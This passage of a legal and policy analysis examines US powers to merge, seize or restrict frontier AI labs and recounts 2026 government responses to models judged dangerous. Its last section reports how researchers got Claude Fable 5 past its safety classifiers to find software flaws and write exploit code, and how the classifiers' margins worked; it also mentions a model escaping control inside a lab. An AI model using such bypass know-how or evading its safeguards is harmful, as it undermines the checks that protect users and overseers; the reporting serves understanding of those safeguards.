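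Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that a supplier can do this without bad intentions, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so by this reasoning the Pentagon could threaten any of them with exclusion.

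On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The California court has permanently blocked the other designation, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in that case.

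The appeals court's decision gives some reason to doubt that judges would read the Defense Production Act narrowly in an emergency. Two of the three judges accepted a broad reading of a national-security law and used it against an American company. But that law governs what the government buys and what its contractors use. A court might be more demanding if the government tried to command a company's private business.

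The courts can also be slow. In this case, nearly seven months passed between Hegseth's formal designation and the appeals court's ruling. If a court blocked a consolidation order for that long, AI's time horizon could more than triple before the government could act.

### Four orders a president might give

No court has decided whether the Act covers any of the orders a consolidation would need. Some of these orders are much closer than others to what presidents have done before.

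If the president ordered every frontier lab to serve the security agencies before its other customers, the order would fall under the Act's ordinary priority power, and the government would very probably win a legal challenge. A lab's best objection would be to unusual terms, as in Anthropic's dispute, or to the size of the order. If the agencies bought all of a lab's computing capacity for a year, the lab could argue that the purchase was really a takeover of its facilities. The Act sets no explicit limit on size, but an order that large would be much riskier for the government to defend in court than one for a tenth of the capacity. Even if upheld, priority orders would leave the labs separate and competing with each other.

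Giving one lab the cloud capacity of the others is a harder case. The president in AI 2027 strengthens OpenBrain this way, though with the rivals' agreement. The government could rely on the allocation power, which has covered services as well as materials and facilities since 1991. A data centre is a facility, and rented time on its chips is a service.

Instead of using allocation, the government could give the favoured lab a defence contract with a priority rating. Under the Commerce rules, the lab would have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, and its cloud company would then have to serve it before its rivals. Section 707 protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey an order under the Act. Some cloud companies might not resist very hard. SpaceXAI, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and also competes with it.

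The displaced labs could argue that allocation has never worked this way. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production, not to choose a winner among rival companies. According to Baker, the government has barely used the power since. The labs could also say that redistributing most of the country's AI chips would control a civilian market and therefore require the finding about scarcity and hardship.

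It would be safer for the president to make the finding, though government lawyers might argue that it applies only to a "material" and that computing time is a service. Trump's 2020 order on medical supplies and Biden's 2022 determination on infant formula both treated applicable services as part of the materials whose distribution they controlled, which weakens that argument.

The second order has perhaps about an even chance of surviving in court. Its chances would be better if the favoured lab really had defence work to do and the other labs kept enough chips to serve their customers. They would be worse if the order left the other labs with no chips, because a court would then see the government relying on one vague verb in a 1950 law to end competition in an industry.

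An order to stop a rival's training run would be harder to defend. The government's best argument comes from the Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. These rules let officials issue directives, a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop producing something or to use a facility for another purpose. If officials can order a factory to stop making cars and make tanks instead, they could try ordering a data centre to stop training one model and train another.

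The comparison's weakness is that the car factory stops because the government needs it for something else. A president who halted a training run because the model was dangerous wouldn't be supplying the national defense with anything. The Act's purpose is to get goods and services produced and delivered. When some states were closing meat plants during the pandemic, Trump used the Act to help keep them open. A court applying the major questions doctrine would probably ask why Congress had put a power to ban AI research in a law about production without ever mentioning it.

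A plain order to stop would therefore probably fail, while an order to hand the chips to a defence project would have about the same chance of succeeding as the second order. That gives the president a reason to describe a safety measure as a defence purchase. The strongest argument for stopping one lab's run is that another project needs the computing power, so the chips wouldn't sit idle. The Act therefore makes it more likely that consolidation would speed AI up, as Forethought feared.

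An order to merge two companies would be the hardest to defend. Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities. It doesn't mention shares, boards or mergers, and the government no longer has the requisition power that might have helped. The government would have its best case if it didn't call the order a merger. Officials could order each lab to accept a contract to develop one model together, call this the development of a critical technology item, and allocate a single data centre for the work.

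Such an order would face most of the objections. It would demand a new product and make each company work with a competitor as well as for the government. Researchers who disliked the project could resign. The labs would also dispute any demand for their weights. On Baker's reading, a lab that sells only access to a model could refuse to hand over the weights because it doesn't ordinarily supply them. A court would be very unlikely to uphold a forced corporate merger, and only somewhat more likely to uphold a forced joint project.

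The government could use Title III to buy into the labs, but only if their owners were willing to sell. The law lets the programme carry over at most $750 million in unspent money from one year to the next, which is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's disclosed computing commitments. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act in the 2027 budget year, much of it for minerals, chemicals and munitions.

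In the Tern example, officials could halt training runs outside the joint project because Congress had passed a law about AI. A president could get much the same result under the Defense Production Act by giving one lab a large defence contract and moving chips to it, but each step could be challenged.

A lab that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant a suspension within days. Even a short suspension could disrupt a merger, because some labs might have handed over their chips while others hadn't.

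### Merging by agreement

A president could avoid many of these arguments by getting the labs to agree. Companies that pooled their research or agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of cooperation between competitors. Section 708 of the Act, in Title VII, lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies. A company later sued under antitrust law can use the agreement as a defence if it kept to the terms.

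The section suits a danger threshold better than Title I does. The president must first find that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense. A CAISI finding that a model could disable a power grid would be good evidence of such conditions. The president or a delegated official then brings the companies together to write the agreement.

The power comes with checks. When Trump delegated it for the pandemic in 2020, his order required the officials to consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission and to get the attorney general's approval first. The officials could propose skipping the consultation if an event that had degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure made an agreement necessary, but Trump himself would have had to approve that. A dangerous test result that hadn't yet damaged anything might not qualify as such an event.

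Trump has since used voluntary agreements to help munitions makers work together in ways that might otherwise look anti-competitive. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that this had been in preparation for nine months. To use section 708 when AI reached a danger threshold, a government would therefore have to negotiate the agreement while the labs were still competing and leave only the final approval for the emergency.

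Such an agreement could start with labs sharing information about attempts to steal their weights. They might then agree on security standards, and later reserve some chips for joint safety research. At the threshold, they could move their frontier training into one project. Because the labs would have consented, the government wouldn't need to rely on a broad reading of the allocation power or argue about whether a joint model was a new product. Staff could still leave, but they might be less inclined to if their own managers had helped design the project.

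The main weakness is that a lab can refuse. The leading lab has the least to gain from sharing, and its refusal would matter most. An agreement that bound only the second and third labs might even help them overtake a more careful leader. The antitrust defence also doesn't settle how the labs should divide the profits or who would own the joint model.

A lab's consent may not be entirely free, either. A president could offer defence contracts to labs that join and threaten to designate the others as supply-chain risks, a threat that the appeals court's ruling makes more credible. The events of 2026 suggest how the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner predicted could happen. Pressure combined with section 708 is a much better legal route for a government that wants consolidation than an order to merge. It may be worse for the labs, because they would find it harder to challenge an agreement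 they had signed than an order.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed on 30 September 2025. A law passed in November moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. So for at least a month in autumn 2025, a president facing a dangerous model couldn't have relied on Title I to issue new orders to the labs.

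Section 708 and the protection from damages in section 707 don't expire with the rest, so the government could have kept sponsoring voluntary agreements during the lapse. A president's separate power to direct energy supplies doesn't expire either, but it is meant to maximize those supplies, so it would be a poor tool for shutting off a data centre's electricity.

Congress avoided another lapse in September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap spending law, changed the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended.

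The new deadline is also the deadline for government funding. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will either pass a large year-end package, extend the deadline again, perhaps into January or March 2027, or do both. The Act will probably survive in some form, since both parties have used it. But a consolidation plan that depends on Title I could fail because of an unrelated budget dispute, and foreign rivals can also see the expiry date.

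The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. In addition to the existing conditions, it would limit Title I to national emergencies that the president has declared, natural disasters declared under federal disaster law, and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by 13 August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Davidson (2026) also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

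The bill would give the labs some protection. A defense secretary who was losing an argument over contract terms couldn't threaten a company with Title I unless an emergency covered the dispute. The bill would do much less to prevent consolidation, because the president declares national emergencies. A president could declare one immediately, whether they believed a model had crossed the threshold or only wanted the model.

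## What other powers exist, and what would a takeover cost?

A president who couldn't merge the labs under the Defense Production Act might claim the power to seize them without a statute authorizing it. President Truman tried this with the steel industry in 1952 and lost in the Supreme Court. That ruling makes a president very dependent on Congress, which also controls federal spending. At late-2026 prices, buying just Anthropic and OpenAI would cost more than $3 trillion.

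### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union planned a strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, because nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, now for the government, and the companies could go on paying dividends. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

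The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

Justice Black's majority opinion for the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) held that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let presidents take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, which then included a requisition power, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants during emergency strikes. Black held that commanding the armed forces didn't entitle Truman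 to take private property at home to prevent a strike, but said that Congress could authorize such a taking.

Although the seizure was unlawful, the government kept the steel mills for most of eight weeks and could then return them in much the same condition. A lab would be harder to restore, because its secrets could spread in that time. The most important ruling might therefore be the first, on whether to suspend the order while the case continued. The steel companies got an early decision partly because the harm from government operation of a going business would be hard to measure, and a lab could make that argument even more strongly.

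### Has Congress said yes, no or nothing?

Lawyers often rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.

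If Congress had already passed a threshold law, a seizure under it would have the strongest legal support. Jackson thought courts should presume such a seizure valid and put a heavy burden of persuasion on anyone who challenged it.

Without such a law, government lawyers would argue that the seizure falls in the zone of twilight. They could say that Congress has never legislated on taking over AI labs, and that it hasn't ruled out a takeover despite having the Hawley-Blumenthal bill before it since September 2025. The president's case would also be stronger if CAISI had just found that a model could disable the power grid.

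But Jackson rejected a similar argument from Truman. Congress had already provided several procedures for such a crisis, and Truman had used none of them. Congress has since let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse and kept only narrower, conditional seizure powers. Seizing a lab without statutory authority would therefore probably count as acting against the will of Congress. An order that only banned copying a model's weights for a few days would have a better chance in court, since it would take much less from the owners.

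The rejected proposal of 1947 also shows a risk of proposing a consolidation law. If Congress rejected a power to merge the labs, a later president would have a weaker legal case for merging them than if nobody had proposed it.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the seizure laws Jackson had in mind, is still in force. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses. This may be the closest existing law to a power to seize an AI lab. But nobody knows whether a court would treat a model as an article or material, and labs mostly sell services. A lab could also keep its independence by filling the order.

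### What the other emergency laws can do to a lab

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president block or restrict certain foreign-related transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains. Only the president can make that declaration, so Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate speech calling AI a national emergency, reported in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, did not activate any powers.

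With IEEPA, a president could stop a lab from serving Chinese customers or taking money from a foreign investor. The Act would be a poor basis for action against a dangerous model that Americans built in California, because that threat isn't foreign. It also lets officials freeze property, but they can confiscate it only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States.

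The Supreme Court limited the Act further in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the case depended on whether a power to "regulate" importation includes taxing it. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts found no mention of tariffs or duties in the Act's list of powers, which includes blocking, directing and prohibiting imports. He also urged courts to be sceptical when a president relies on an emergency to take over a power that belongs to Congress, though fewer justices supported that part of his opinion than the part about the wording.

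IEEPA doesn't mention merging or operating companies either. It does include the words "direct and compel", so its text would support an order about a lab's foreign transactions better than it supported a tariff. The lab might still have a defense, because IEEPA doesn't let presidents restrict trade in informational materials. Courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

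*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) considers whether a president could make labs submit models for government vetting. It dismisses IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 in a few lines, because both would need "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject. But the paper is about peacetime testing, and the Communications Act is considerably stronger in wartime.

If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, section 706 of the Communications Act allows the government to close or take control of any wire communication facility, with compensation for the owner. This power could cover the cables and switching equipment that connect a data centre to its customers, and officials might use it to cut off a lab's users within hours. A training run inside one building could continue, because the chips there don't need a public network to exchange data. The government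 could also control the cables of three labs at once, but that wouldn't make their researchers work together.

The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a war or emergency. A 2018 law lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. A strict rule on model weights and training methods could therefore prevent some of a lab's researchers from doing their work. The department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. The law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, which makes export controls faster to use and harder to challenge than orders under the Defense Production Act.

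Export controls work mainly as a threat, because they can't make a lab hand over its model or stop its American staff from training the next one. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defence official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that didn't cooperate with the government. A lab might accept a "voluntary" merger to avoid losing its foreign staff.

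Secrecy laws cover even less. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. A lab can avoid such an order by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act goes further and treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it. If a model could produce a workable bomb design, the Energy Department might ask a court to block the model's release. The Act wouldn't help with a model that was dangerous for other reasons, such as an ability to hack banks or automate AI research.

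A court order blocking publication may come too late, even for nuclear secrets. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An order blocking the release of an American model would be just as futile if a foreign lab had already released an equally capable one.

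Ball and Frazier suggest leaving the lab alone and protecting the likely targets of an attack. If CAISI found that a model was about to expose hospitals or power companies to attack, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could declare that a significant incident was imminent. That would release money from an existing fund to find and fix weaknesses. The plan depends on labs showing CAISI their models two or three weeks before release. Ball and Frazier think labs would do this voluntarily to avoid blame for an attack. The plan wouldn't help if the danger came from a model escaping control inside the lab.

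### What the government would owe the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so model weights probably count too.

If the government takes property outright, it usually owes the market value on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Courts try to ignore price changes caused by the government's own project, so officials couldn't announce a takeover, wait for the shares to crash, and then pay the lower price.

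A finding that a model is dangerous would complicate compensation for a takeover. If the law already forbids selling access to a model that can disable a power grid, the model has lost much of its commercial value whether or not the government takes it. Shareholders would reply that the finding was the first step in the takeover. A judge would have to separate the finding's effect on the share price from the takeover's, perhaps using a single afternoon's trading.

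Temporary operation is cheaper, but the government still has to pay. In 1943 it took over the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and held those of the Pewee Coal Company from May to October. Pewee's managers stayed on as agents of the government. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this was a real taking, so the government had to bear losses from operating the mines. Pewee received $2,241.26 for wage increases that a government board had ordered. Leaving a lab's managers in their jobs, as Truman did with the steel companies, wouldn't exempt the government from paying.

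Compensating a lab for lost customers could cost the government far more than running the lab. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The government normally pays for a building it occupies, not for the business the owner loses. But in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the company's customer routes also had value, and that the government had to pay for any loss in that value. If officials used a lab's chips for a secret project for a year, many of its customers would move to a competitor, and the shareholders could claim for at least part of that loss.

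People who rent chips might get less compensation. In 1918 the government took a steel company's whole output for the year, and a trader lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused the trader compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. Yet in 1931 the Court awarded compensation to a paper mill that had lost its own right to draw water when the government took over a power company's supply. A lab that leases a particular data centre looks more like the paper mill, while one that buys computing time from a cloud company looks more like the steel trader. Moving rented chips from one lab to another might therefore cost the government much less than buying either lab.

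### The sum at late-2026 prices

OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that by early November the company had settled for a smaller round at $1.25 trillion. It may have first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

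Anthropic's IPO price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on 19 November, the day after the price was set, and the shares rose to $111.50, which made Anthropic worth about $2 trillion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts the value at the offering price at $1.4 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure includes employees' share options and restricted shares, which seems to explain the difference.

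Together the two companies were worth about $3.25 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2025. The Pentagon's $30.4 billion request for its Defense Production Act work in 2027 would cover less than 1% of the companies' value. The cost of adding Google's or Meta's AI division is also hard to estimate, because neither division has its own share price.

The table gives rough costs for Anthropic alone. The rent of 5% a year is an assumption, and the other annual figures are the company's recent results scaled to twelve months.

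| What the government pays for | Rough cost | Multiple of the $30.4 billion request |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company, at its first-day value | $2,000 billion | 66 |
| The whole company, at the offering price | $1,500 billion | 49 |
| One year's use, at a rent of 5% of first-day value | $100 billion | 3.3 |
| One year's use, replacing all revenue | $68 billion | 2.2 |
| One year's use, covering current losses | $13 billion | 0.4 |

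Replacing all revenue would overpay the owners if the government also covered running costs. Covering current losses would probably underpay them, since investors value Anthropic for its future profits. Anthropic lost $104 billion on paper in the first nine months of 2026, but the last row leaves out the $94.3 billion that came from changes in the value of its financing agreements.

The cost of a takeover depends heavily on its date. A News estimates that Anthropic's value rose by roughly $600 billion on its first day of trading, almost 20 times the Pentagon's request. A government that took over the company on Thursday instead of Wednesday could have owed that much more.

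A buyer would also inherit Anthropic's computing commitments of about $900 billion. Investors already take these into account when they value the shares, so adding them to the price would count them twice. But the government would need the cash to meet them, including about $70 billion in the first year, which is more than twice the Pentagon's request.

So Congress could pay for a year of temporary operation with a large emergency appropriation, but an outright purchase would require borrowing on a scale normally seen in wars and pandemics. Cost is also a reason not to wait. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November, and a lab that had just built a model powerful enough to cross the threshold might be worth even more.

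### A law written in advance

Congress can solve most of these legal problems by passing a statute before any model crosses the threshold. The Atomic Energy Act is a useful precedent. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, but only under federal licence. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the Act already allows the government to order a licensed plant to operate or to enter it to recover nuclear material, and requires the government to compensate the owner.

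A law on AI labs could use the same approach. The periods and percentages in this outline are suggestions.

| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A test, score and scoring rule approved by Congress, with separate evidence of danger required before a merger |
| Decider | The Secretary of Commerce, within seven days of receiving CAISI's result |
| Duration | 30 days for guarding weights and 180 days for a joint project, unless Congress votes to extend them |
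| Compensation | Rent for temporary use, with 75% of the government's estimate paid at once and a court setting the final amount |
| Court review | One named appeals court, with a ruling within 14 days and no sharing of secrets between labs before then |
| Return | A fixed date for giving back staff, chips and weights, and a plan for selling any shares the government has acquired |

The Secretary might refuse to act. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. Even a clear law that the courts have upheld can have no effect if the president doesn't want to enforce it. The consolidation law could let CAISI's director order guards for a model's weights if the Secretary missed the deadline, but a president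 could dismiss the director to stop this.

The opposite danger is that a president takes emergency powers and never gives them up. Jackson thought such powers were compatible with free government only if someone outside the executive controlled them. His example was Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend individual rights. German governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years. Hitler then persuaded the president to suspend the rights again, and they were never restored. The outline therefore makes the powers expire unless Congress votes to extend them. If Congress had to vote to end them, the president could veto the measure, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

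The law should also specify what officials can't use it for. A Washington Post report, retold in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, claimed that defence leaders had considered using that Act to pressure Nvidia into bringing back its chief executive. A Pentagon official denied it. An opinion article in Common Dreams proposes a licensing law for AI labs and warns that it mustn't become a way to extract favours, such as unrestricted military use of a model.

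The same article proposes that the government be able to pause training regardless of a lab's "take-or-pay" contracts, which make a customer pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. Without some relief, a lab that obeyed a pause could go bankrupt paying for idle chips. But cancelling the contracts would move the loss to the cloud companies, which might seek compensation themselves. The law would have to specify who pays, perhaps by having the government cover the rent until the pause ends.

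The 75% rule comes from section 706 of the Communications Act. An owner who thinks the president's offer is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. This works well for temporary use, but if the government bought Anthropic outright, the first payment would be about $1.5 trillion. Congress could allow payment in government bonds, but a law meant for emergencies should probably authorize only temporary control and leave purchases to a later vote.

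The terms for giving the labs back may be the hardest part to write. Truman's order promised to return the steel mills once the Secretary thought the government no longer needed them and could expect them to keep running effectively, but it set no date. More recently, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) criticises Washington for acquiring stakes in 40 companies without an exit strategy. The danger that justified taking over the labs may also remain. If a model can still help someone make a pathogen after 180 days, the government can't hand it back for unrestricted sale. It might return the chips and staff on time, keep the dangerous model under guard, and pay for what it keeps. Each lab would also need some right to the joint model that its researchers had helped build.

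### Could a legislature do this in a day?

In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to let Britain's last two blast furnaces close. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that evening. It let ministers direct the company to keep the furnaces running and take control of the site if the company refused. Managers who disobeyed risked prison.

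The Act left Jingye as the owner, set no expiry date and left compensation to later regulations. It gave ministers control quickly by postponing the questions that Pewee and Kimball fought over for years. The task was also simpler than merging AI labs, because it was clear what a working blast furnace looked like and ministers mainly had to keep it supplied with coal and iron ore.

A British government with a majority can usually get an urgent bill through the House of Commons, and courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. An American bill has to pass both houses, often with 60 votes in the Senate, and opponents can then challenge the law in court as unconstitutional. Congress could act within days of a disaster, but it would be less likely to do so over a test result if no one had been harmed yet.

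Britain also has less to take over. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could give orders to its British staff and offices. But its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and a British minister couldn't seize chips or weights in an American data centre.

China has the least need for a new law, because the state already steers its labs without owning them. It can review their data and cybersecurity, and a 2010 law lets it requisition civilian resources, with compensation, during a national defence mobilization. It can also buy influence cheaply. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board.

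The Cairo Review describes how Beijing could gain more control through compute. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms, and the latest five-year plan provides for leasing computing capacity and for monitoring and allocating it nationally. If the state owned most of the useful chips, officials could direct them to one lab and leave the others unable to keep up, as an American president might try to do under the Defense Production Act. The Chinese labs would have little chance of stopping this in court, and the state wouldn't have to buy any of them. It would still need their engineers to stay, which is why China's planners also promise better pay and support for private companies.

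## What has the US government done when a model was judged dangerous?

The United States has no law like the one outlined above, but in 2026 its officials had to respond three times after someone judged a frontier model dangerous. They acted most forcefully when the evidence was arguably weakest.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
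| When | April | June | July to September |
| Who judged the danger | Anthropic | The Commerce Department, after a report from Amazon | OpenAI, and investigators after the break-in |
| Evidence | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | A way around the model's safeguards | A real attack on another company |
| What the government did | Negotiated access for itself | Required a licence for every foreign user | Opened an investigation and agreed a voluntary accord |
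| Authority | None needed | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None for the accord |
| How it ended | A safeguarded model of the same class went on sale in June | The government lifted the order after 18 days | The labs promised internal controls and outside audits |

### Mythos: the company decides

In April Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software and exploiting them. It gave Mythos to selected companies first so they could repair their systems. According to Ball and Frazier, the federal government also got access after negotiations between Anthropic and the White House.

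The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours. This finding is the best evidence against those who dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. But OpenAI soon had a model with similar skills, so Anthropic's restraint gave defenders only a limited amount of time.

The government wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for future attacks.

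Mythos also changed the administration's policy, which until then had been mostly to leave AI companies alone. In May the Commerce Department announced that xAI, Google and Microsoft would join OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the government test their unreleased models. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*).

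President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 20 May asking AI labs to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the ceremony when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight lobbying campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a version on 2 June that asked for up to 30 days.

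### Fable 5: the government steps in

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Government testers had helped attack those safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had also approved the release.

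At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, who had first got Fable three days earlier.

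Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Other experts doubted that the law reached this far. Customers abroad usually send questions to a model over the internet rather than receiving a copy of it, and the export regulations don't control that kind of remote access. If a court had agreed with these experts, the department might still have been able to restrict transfers of the model weights, but not ordinary use of the model. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so the legal question wasn't settled.

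### What was wrong with Fable?

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, alerted officials. Amazon supplies Anthropic with much of its computing, so one of the lab's biggest suppliers seems to have set off the order against it. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become something like regulators of frontier AI.

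In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that their letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The copy of the letter seen by Reuters does mention a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get access to the models. According to the Cairo Review, officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos's abilities, but this probably wasn't the main reason for the directive.

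Anthropic mainly objected that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It later tested other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, keeping Fable from Chinese users would not have denied them the capability described in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

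The disagreement was partly about what to measure. Officials seem to have asked whether someone could get around the safeguards, while Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain by doing so. Probably no current model would meet the first standard for release, because Anthropic doubts that any lab can block every bypass. The company warned that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases.

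Anthropic also offered an explanation for why a harmless task had been blocked. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic had set them to stop many requests that were probably innocent too. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got past the blocks on requests within that margin, but had not reached the abilities the classifiers were meant to block access to.

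Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

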